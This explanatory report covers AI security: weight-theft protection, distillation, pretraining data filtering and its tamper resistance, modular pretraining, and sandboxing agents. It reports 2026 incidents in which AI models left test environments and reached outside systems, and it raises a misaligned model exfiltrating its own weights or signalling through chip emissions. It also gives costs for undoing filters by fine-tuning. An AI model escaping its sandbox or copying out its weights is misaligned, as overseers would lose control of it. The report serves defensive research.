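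The limit leaves room for much legitimate work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 megabits per second can carry about 310,000 tokens a second, or 27 billion a day. That is plenty for many research teams, but a public service with 100 million daily users could send each of them only 270 tokens a day, or about 200 words. This difference may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely restrict legitimate use.

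Thiergart and colleagues leave developers to choose a limit on outgoing data based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect. They suggest ways to use less of that limit, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from an answer before the answer leaves the enclave. They also point out that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave.

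The limit would also hinder training across several sites, because the machines have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, data too large for the connection has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. The task force lists this as an open question because it might make such training impossible.

When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold model weights.

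### How well developers protect their weights now

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives it as "at or below" SL3, which could mean a larger shortfall.

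Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what they would need against a state like China.

The rating has some weaknesses as evidence. Its sources are anonymous, and Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems when making the assessments. An outsider could miss protections that a company keeps secret for good reason, or flaws that only an insider would see.

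But Anthropic's own account is similar. Faisal reports that in August 2026 the company described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard. RAND's definition of SL3 covers insiders, so this admission fits a rating slightly below SL3 better than a rating of SL3.

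If the rating is right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state. Money is part of the reason, and so is the pressure to develop new models quickly. Mehta reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow development. A company that takes these steps alone risks falling behind competitors that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

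### Copying a model without taking the file

A rival can get much of a model's value without stealing the weights, for example by learning how the developer built it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to RAND's earlier study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the theft of techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They found 44 ways to steal such knowledge, again in nine categories, and proposed five levels of protection to match the five classes of attacker.

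Methods that protect weights can completely fail to protect research ideas. An important technique may take only a few lines of code or a short conversation to explain, and a visitor may pick it up from a glance at a screen. A 10-kilobyte note would pass through the 10-megabit connection in less than a hundredth of a second. Know-how is also scattered across documents, chat messages and people's memories, so there is no single file to protect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace chat system, through flaws in other companies' products. A chat system is very likely to contain research ideas, even though it is unlikely to contain terabytes of weights.

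Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main remedy, so that each person knows only what their work requires and few people know a complete method. At the lower levels this mostly extends what companies already do, but at the top levels it could involve isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers who cannot discuss their work with colleagues will probably make slower progress. Protecting weights is likely to be less disruptive, because most researchers never need to see them.

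Stolen know-how is less immediately dangerous than stolen weights, because the thief still needs data, chips and time to train a model. But the know-how stays valuable longer, because a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while a stolen model becomes outdated.

The other way is distillation, in which a rival sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The result is an imperfect copy that tends to be best at whatever the questions covered. The rival decides which behavior to copy, so it can leave out the refusals.

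RAND included distillation among its 38 methods, but in 2024 its experts were very unsure how well such attacks would work. More evidence is now available, including disclosures in February 2026 that, according to Just Security, documented distillation on an industrial scale. Google's threat researchers reported attempts against its Gemini models and an increase in such attacks over the previous year. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid service.

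A limit on outgoing data does little to stop a rival from collecting the model's answers, because the limit is meant to let answers through. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which would pass through the 10-megabit connection in under an hour. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on how much one account can ask, but a rival can open many accounts. The surest protection is not to offer the model to the public. That is possible for the isolated research model in the SL5 draft, but not for a company that depends on selling access.

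### Choosing a level in advance

A developer can specify all of these measures before training because none of them depends on what the model turns out to be good at. In practice, the measures need to be in place by then, because developers save copies of the weights during training, and a late copy is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

Deciding how much security to buy does require a forecast, because RAND ties its security levels to attackers, and which attackers come depends on what the model is worth to them. On December 2, 2026, according to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance. Spy agencies have reason to want a model that can make such discoveries, so a developer that had planned only for criminals would have chosen too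 low a level.

A rough forecast is enough. The developer only needs to predict whether the model will be among the most capable in the world, not whether it will be good at a particular task such as breaking codes. The planned computation and expected loss are a fair guide to whether it will be among the most capable, and a developer that is unsure can assume that it will be. RAND suggests that developers might apply strong protection by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them.

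RAND warns against assuming that a state won't steal a model just because the market price of the software flaw it would need exceeds the model's value. Even if a flaw in a web browser sells for $500,000, states keep a stock of such flaws and use them in many operations, so one more attack costs them far less than the market price.

AI also strengthens attackers, which makes the choice harder. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The work was part of a bug-hunting program, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Breaking into a company is only one step towards stealing its weights, but the three-person team got further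 than most developers would have expected of an attacker that size. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, expects AI to keep strengthening attackers with few resources.

RAND's lists of measures can go out of date even though its definitions of the levels stay the same. SL3 means protection against crime syndicates, but if AI gives syndicates skills that only intelligence agencies had in 2024, the 2024 measures for SL3 will no longer stop them. The developer therefore has to forecast the abilities of other companies' models as well as its own, over the whole period in which its weights are worth stealing.

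A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might try to copy its own weights out, so Thiergart and colleagues count it as a kind of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specifically for this, but they expect most of the defenses against states to help. Hardware limits are harder for such a model to get around than software limits, though not impossible. The draft calls for shielded racks around the machines partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages through the electromagnetic signals its chips give off.

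## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can make a stolen model less dangerous by filtering hazardous subjects out of its training data, so that it knows less about them. Data filtering also helps against users who trick a model into ignoring its refusal training, and against anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI of its own experiments, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to build one, even if it never refuses.

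A developer can instead deal with the knowledge after training, by teaching the finished model to refuse or by using "unlearning" methods, which are extra training meant to erase a subject. These methods have a poor record when an attacker has the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's summary, reports that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore an ability, and the main claim for data filtering is that it makes models much more tamper-resistant.

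### How a filter works

Training data for a large model includes at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered out hazardous biology in two stages. They had a language model extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the whole training set for those terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.

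The remaining 8% went to a classifier, a small neural network that estimates how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labeled examples. They removed any document whose estimate was above a chosen threshold.

The keyword search takes little computation, but it can also catch harmless documents, such as a hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens twice. The classifier can distinguish that leaflet from a paper on making a virus more infectious, but it needs more computation per document. It ran only on the documents that the keyword search had caught, so it added just 0.83% to the computation used in training.

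The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose that 100,000 documents in a set of 100 million are hazardous. (These figures are invented.)

| Threshold | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99,000 | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Lenient | 90,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

The strict filter misses a tenth as many hazardous documents but removes ten times as much harmless text. Even the lenient filter removes more than five harmless documents for each hazardous one, because hazardous documents are rare. The harmless documents removed also tend to be on related subjects, so a filter for weapons biology is much more likely to remove a paper on vaccines than a cookbook.

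A developer can measure a classifier's mistakes on labeled documents, but this is a poor guide to how well the filter will work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was a large language model given written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. They used a small fine-tuned model instead, and tried adding the large one as a second check. A model trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

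Chen and colleagues suspect the problem came from their labeled documents, which were written by language models and look different from real web pages and papers. Training a model on the filtered data may be the only way to find out whether a filter works. A developer can do this with a small model first, so the filter can still be ready before the large one is trained.

### The first large experiments

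For their main test, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, with the only difference being whether the data had been filtered. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose.

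Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which counts only the part of the score above guessing:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

The drop is real but small, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The experiment is better evidence that filtering can spare harmless skills than that it can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model that would otherwise have a lot of it. It also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

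O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they used a "strong" filter that removed every document the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase with more specialized text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

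The researchers had to fix the biology part of WMDP before using it, because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on it. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a second version that never shows the model the four options together, so it can't compare them.

On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still answered more questions correctly, whether from knowledge or by guessing, than models treated with the best methods applied after training. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

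The models differed more when the researchers attacked them by fine-tuning each one on hazardous biology for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. In a series of forum posts, O'Brien (2026) writes that the filtered models improved at hazardous biology under this attack but remained well below the unfiltered one.

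Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which contained no hazardous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering. The models protected by circuit breaking can't have relearned weapons biology from unrelated articles, so they must still have had the knowledge.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it was also shown the summaries. Circuit breaking helped, because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject whether the information comes from memory or from the prompt. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the summary, none of the defenses worked, alone or combined. This matters for any model with internet access, because it can look up what its developer left out.

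They also tried teaching a model false biology, rather than only withholding the hazardous papers. They had a language model rewrite those papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

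### Filtering words instead of documents

If one paragraph of a long article is hazardous, a filter that works on whole documents has to discard the article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They had reason to think that small fragments matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

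Their models were too small to show real weapons knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the method left those tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computation had gone to waste. Suppose a filtered model uses $C$ operations in training and ends up with a certain loss on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss after a smaller number of operations, $C_0$. The slowdown is

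$$\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the slowdown grew with size. For the largest, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token replacement. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology but did not hurt its performance in other subjects.

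The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to learning medicine from data with almost no medicine in it. An attacker can train on nothing but medical papers, so the figure doesn't measure how much extra work an attack would take. Restoring the medical knowledge of the largest token-filtered model took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after a leading unlearning method. For the document-filtered model, it took only 1.5 times as many.

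Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model can't refuse requests on a subject it doesn't recognize. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing other questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering probably works here because the model only has to separate words it has learned from words it hasn't.

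Errors in the labels were a bigger problem. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a slightly higher error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then learned other material somewhat less well. Their labels also came from language models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labeling.

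Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the removed medical documents to make the model worse at predicting them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before its loss on such papers fell to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. At about 1 billion weights, a model trained only with filtering needed 100,000 tokens, while one that also had the reverse steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with each increase in model size.

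The 100,000-token figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's filtered models withstood. The models differed in size and the filters differed in strictness, but much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning enough facts to answer exam questions. After the longest attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran, the model with the reverse steps was no better protected on medical questions than a token-filtered one.

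### Models of proteins and genomes

Some of the most worrying biological knowledge is in specialized models. A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences, much as an ordinary language model learns from text, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and several have left viral sequences out of the training data as their main safeguard.

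Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of one protein language model with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the proteins in a large public database and others without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

Filtering reduced the larger models' knowledge of viruses more than the smaller models'. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. On proteins from other organisms, the filtered models improved 99% as much. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filters work better at scale. A larger model can learn more from data on a subject, so it loses more when that data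 is removed.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. This restored nearly all of the lost performance, and for the largest model it cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing time. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance, but the cost would still be low if these figures were off by half.

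On the main measure, restoring the model with 3 billion weights cost three to six times as much as restoring one with 650 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of weights, which nobody has tested, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost up to about $8,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had already found something similar in Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data. Wei's team used a new set of tests, BioRiskEval, to measure how far fine-tuning on some viruses would carry over to others.

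What the model learned from fine-tuning carried over very well within a genus, a group of closely related species. The researchers held back one species and fine-tuned the model on its relatives. In less than one hour on a single high-end chip, the model learned to predict the missing species' sequences as well as it predicted harmless ones from its original training. Generalizing between genera was much harder. In one family of viruses, 20 times as much fine-tuning closed only part of the gap, and in another, more than 20 times as much made no significant difference.

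Filtering may not have removed all of the knowledge. Wei and colleagues trained a very simple statistical model on the numbers Evo 2 computes internally, without altering Evo 2 itself. With it, they could predict the effects of mutations in viruses about as well as they could with a model trained on unfiltered data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account of the work, concludes that dangerous knowledge sometimes "was never truly gone in the first place". Viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms they infect, so a model trained on those organisms' genomes has already learned a lot about viruses.

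These results affect how broad a filter should be. Leaving out a single dangerous species is nearly useless if its relatives stay in, because the model can learn about it from them. Leaving out whole families works better, but only for those families. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some families of viruses, the model's grasp of the rest hardly changed. They also found diminishing returns, with the removal of 42 times as many proteins increasing the damage to the model's grasp of viruses by a factor of only 1.6.

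### What "tamper-resistant" means at these prices

Maiwald and colleagues also put a price on undoing the filter in O'Brien's experiment, and arrived at less than $100. A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

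operations. At the speed and rental price that Maiwald's team assumed for their own models, that is about 10 hours on one chip and a little over $40.

Strictly, this is the cost of the longest attack that O'Brien's team ran, and their filtered models were still well below the unfiltered one at the end of it. Undoing the filter completely would cost more, but probably not much more, because O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can fine-tune a model at all could run a few thousand more steps for very little extra money. The whole attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

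The table compares the experiments. Two of the studies gave no dollar figures, so theirs are calculated at $4 per chip-hour, the rate Maiwald's team assumed.

| Experiment | Model | Result of fine-tuning | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | Partial recovery on hazardous biology questions | Under $100 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Language, 1 billion weights | Full recovery in predicting medical papers | Under 1 cent |
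| Glarou and Jaggi, with reverse steps | Language, 1 billion weights | Full recovery in predicting medical papers | 4 cents |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion weights | Full recovery in predicting viral proteins | $47 to $79 |
| Wei and colleagues, same genus | Genomes, 7 billion weights | Full recovery in predicting a missing species | $3 |
| Wei and colleagues, mutations | Genomes, 7 billion weights | Most of the gap closed in predicting mutation effects | $116 |

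"Tamper-resistant" is therefore a relative term. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training, but the document filter that Rathi and Radford tested withstood only 1.5 times as much as unlearning did. Even a tenfold advantage costs little to overcome, because the methods applied after training are weak, and a cost of $100 won't deter anyone who wants the knowledge badly enough to fine-tune a model for it.

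Filtering can protect an open-weight model only if the attacker lacks something other than computing time, such as data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. That is plausible for laboratory know-how that few people have written down, but it doesn't apply to viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

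Maiwald and colleagues accept that some attackers may also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Filtering would stop these people, who presumably outnumber those with the skill. But the group is shrinking, because AI systems can now do much of the work of running a training experiment.

An attacker who already has the dangerous documents could still benefit from a model that can act on them. Similarly, by autumn 2026 AI agents were helping O'Brien a great deal with programming, even though he already knew how to program. A more reassuring argument in 2025 was that a model adds little if it has to learn from the same documents, because the attacker can read them. O'Brien relied on a version of this argument when he wrote the paper and now thinks that was a mistake. The argument fitted the chatbots of the time, which mostly answered questions.

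O'Brien now worries that his paper was "too rosy" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve. He is thinking of companies such as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, which has said it filtered training data to limit a new model's hacking ability. He thinks the results on Moonshot's own private tests look weak.

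The cost of fine-tuning the missing knowledge back in matters much less when the developer keeps the weights. A user who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Here filtering is a second line of defense behind refusals and monitoring, and it fails for different reasons. A clever prompt can get past a refusal, but it can't extract information the model never learned, so the user would have to supply that information in the prompt.

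### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer who wanted one version for the public and another for virologists would have to train two models from scratch, which is far too expensive for the largest models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get versions of a model with and without hazardous knowledge from a single training run. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of units, or module, to each layer of the network for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on general text, the main part of the network learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology module always learns, and the main part learns only some of the time. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore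 ends up in the module. The developer can delete the module from the public version and keep it in the version for a trusted laboratory.

Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and held up about equally well against a small amount of fine-tuning. Each subject can be switched on or off separately, which gives 16 versions of the model. They needed five filtered models for the comparison, so GRAM took a fifth as much compute to train. GRAM also worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

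It may also cope better with bad labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that labeling is expensive at scale and that larger models learn more from each example, so even a few mislabeled hazardous documents could teach a dangerous skill. Roland and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing the labels from half of their data. The filtered model then did as well on the hazardous subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model did as well as one that had completed 60%, so it still knew a good deal about those subjects. GRAM probably did better than filtering because a module that has begun to specialize in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology.

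Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge from anyone who steals the model, and GRAM gives up this advantage. The developer's own copy contains every module, including the hazardous ones, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as any other model. A developer could still delete the modules before publishing the weights, and the published model would be much like a filtered one.

No company is known to rely on GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" but states that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Nobody has tested GRAM on the largest models, or checked whether the later stages of training would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

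### Subjects that a filter can't isolate

Filtering and GRAM both rely on a clear boundary between hazardous subjects and others. But weapons biology overlaps with medicine, and offensive hacking overlaps with fixing software. Anthropic thinks some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

Filtering has worked best on facts, and less well on attitudes and habits. A detail of how a particular virus spreads appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them has few other ways to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. The reason may be, as O'Brien's team suggest, that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go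 along with a harmful request, so removing examples doesn't remove the tendency. Seeing examples may even help the model learn what to avoid.

General skills are even harder to filter out. A developer could remove programming from the training data, but the model would then lack one of the main skills customers pay for. Removing only texts about hacking would leave the model more useful but might do little to prevent hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, got its skill at attacking software from more general training. O'Brien thinks developers might still be able to filter out offensive security while keeping ordinary software engineering. He thinks this would be a big win but expects it to be difficult.

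Leaving material out of the training data probably works least well against deception. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing descriptions of the tests and monitoring that developers use. This could keep a model from learning useful facts, such as what a trap set by its testers looks like. It would not remove the skill of deception, because a model can learn to keep track of who knows what from any novel with a secret in it, or any account of a negotiation or a poker game.

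A very capable model might also work out what its developer removed. One reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a model could derive a weapon from ordinary physics and chemistry, using the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere. The models in these experiments were much too weak to do this. Rathi and Radford found that filters worked better on larger models in all of their experiments, but they suggest that this trend could eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

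### What the developer has to decide beforehand

A developer has to specify a filter before training. The filter removes only the subjects someone has listed, so any unlisted hazard stays in the data. Whoever chooses those subjects also has considerable power. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could turn safety methods into tools of censorship, points out that the same technique can keep a model from learning about any subject. Few organizations can afford to train a large model this way, but anyone who alters widely used public datasets could influence other companies' models without their knowledge.

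Outsiders can rarely check what a company has chosen to remove. When EleutherAI published its results in 2025, some developers said that they filtered data for safety, but none described how. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more open about the limits of such filtering, stating that the developers of the Beam language model removed sexual content and personal information but left filters for individual hazards to future work.

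To choose how strict to make the filter, a developer has to predict something about the model as well as the subject. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion tokens, of which one in 10,000 is hazardous, and the filter catches 99% of those. That leaves 10 million hazardous tokens. A model that needs many repetitions to learn a fact might learn little from them, while one that learns from a single example might learn a great deal. The developer therefore needs to estimate how efficiently the model will learn, though not what it will be good at. No setting will work for every model, because a capable enough one can work out the missing material by reasoning, and even a weak one can read what a user gives it.

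Removing too much material is easier to correct than removing too little. A developer that removes too much can put the material back by training the model further, which Rathi and Radford expect to be fairly cheap for the developer. If tests on the finished model reveal a dangerous subject that the filter missed, the developer has to choose between unlearning, which attackers can easily undo, and retraining the model from the beginning. A developer that is unsure about a subject therefore has good reason to leave it out at first.

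## Limiting what a model can reach and act on

Filtering hazardous subjects out of the training data does little good if the finished model can look them up online. A developer therefore also has to decide what the model can access and do. A model with no tools can only return text to its user. With tools, data and a memory of its earlier steps, the same model becomes an agent that can run programs, send email or spend money for hours without a person directing each step.

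Computer security already has methods for limiting programs that nobody fully trusts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends applying these methods to agents instead of treating AI security as a separate field. The methods suit an unpredictable model because security engineers designed them for programs that might contain unknown faults or be taken over by an attacker.

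### What a developer can limit

| Limit | What the developer decides beforehand | Harm it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Which machines and files the model can touch | Damage to other systems |
| No network by default | Which outside addresses, if any, it can contact | Attacks on outsiders, and data leaving |
| Least privilege | Which data it can read or change for this task | Misuse of access that the task never needed |
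| Short-lived credentials | When each password or digital key stops working | Misuse after the job is over |
| Spending, rate and time limits | How much it can spend or do, and for how long | The size of a loss before anyone notices |
| Human approval | Which actions must wait for a person | Mistakes that nobody can undo |

All of these limits depend mainly on the task. Someone who sets up an agent to install software updates has to know which files an update changes, but doesn't need a list of everything else the model can do.

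Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that lets an update agent change any file on its computers. A malicious employee asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes records that an investigator would need. A better-trained model might have refused, but the company would not have had to rely on the model's judgment if the agent had lacked permission to alter the logs.

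The system should check an agent's permissions every time the agent uses them. If it checks only at start-up, the agent can keep using access it should have lost hours ago. For the same reason, the agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is complete. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the job, but it stops a stolen key from working afterwards.

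Limits on spending and time can be combined into a ceiling. Let $L$ be the most an agent can spend on one order, $n$ the number of orders it can place per hour, and $T$ the number of hours before its credential expires. The most it can spend is

$$L \times n \times T.$$

An agent limited to $200 an order and five orders an hour can spend at most $8,000 in eight hours. This ceiling holds however capable the model is, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. Ten agents with separate credentials could still spend $80,000 between them. The agencies therefore want to stop agents from changing their own permissions, or from passing them to other agents without an expiry time and a record. A spending limit also doesn't restrict what the agent buys, and a dangerous chemical may be cheap.

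Human approval takes time, so developers have to save it for actions that matter. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. If only 1% are hard to undo, checking those would take 10 minutes. The agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that should wait for a person. They also insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own mistakes from review. Approval still depends on the person understanding the request, which gets harder as the model's work becomes more technical.

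### A missing connection and a software rule

Telling a model not to use the internet is the weakest way to keep it offline, because it works only if the model obeys. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, warns organizations not to rely solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

A firewall, a program that blocks forbidden network traffic, doesn't need the model's cooperation. But it has to handle every connection attempt correctly, its code may have flaws, and someone has to write its rules correctly and keep it switched on. A computer with no network hardware needs no such rules, and no program running on it can turn on hardware that isn't there. An inspector can confirm that the hardware is missing by looking at the machine, while the only way to find out whether a firewall works is to test it.

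Security experts interviewed by the trade publication CRN thought ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models that are best at hacking, and they favored physical separation instead (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

Physically isolating a large model is harder than isolating a single computer. The model trains on thousands of linked machines, so the developer can remove only the group's outside connections. Inside the group, software has to keep projects separate. People also have to bring data in and take results out.

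### Two kinds of failure in 2026

Isolation failed at leading developers in 2026. In July, OpenAI models left a test environment configured without direct internet access and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic separately disclosed four cases in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

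OpenAI's models were capable enough to get past a boundary that was in place, whereas in the Anthropic cases the boundary was never in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) draws the same contrast and describes its models as reaching the internet by "an open path". A much less capable model could have done that too.

A developer can prevent failures like Anthropic's by checking that the environment is sealed before each test, without forecasting the model's abilities. Preventing failures like OpenAI's takes a stronger boundary, and designing one requires estimating what the model might get through.

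Experience with older models can make that estimate too low. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its previous models had stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying. A developer who had watched only the older models could easily have thought the sandbox was strong, when those models had just not persisted.

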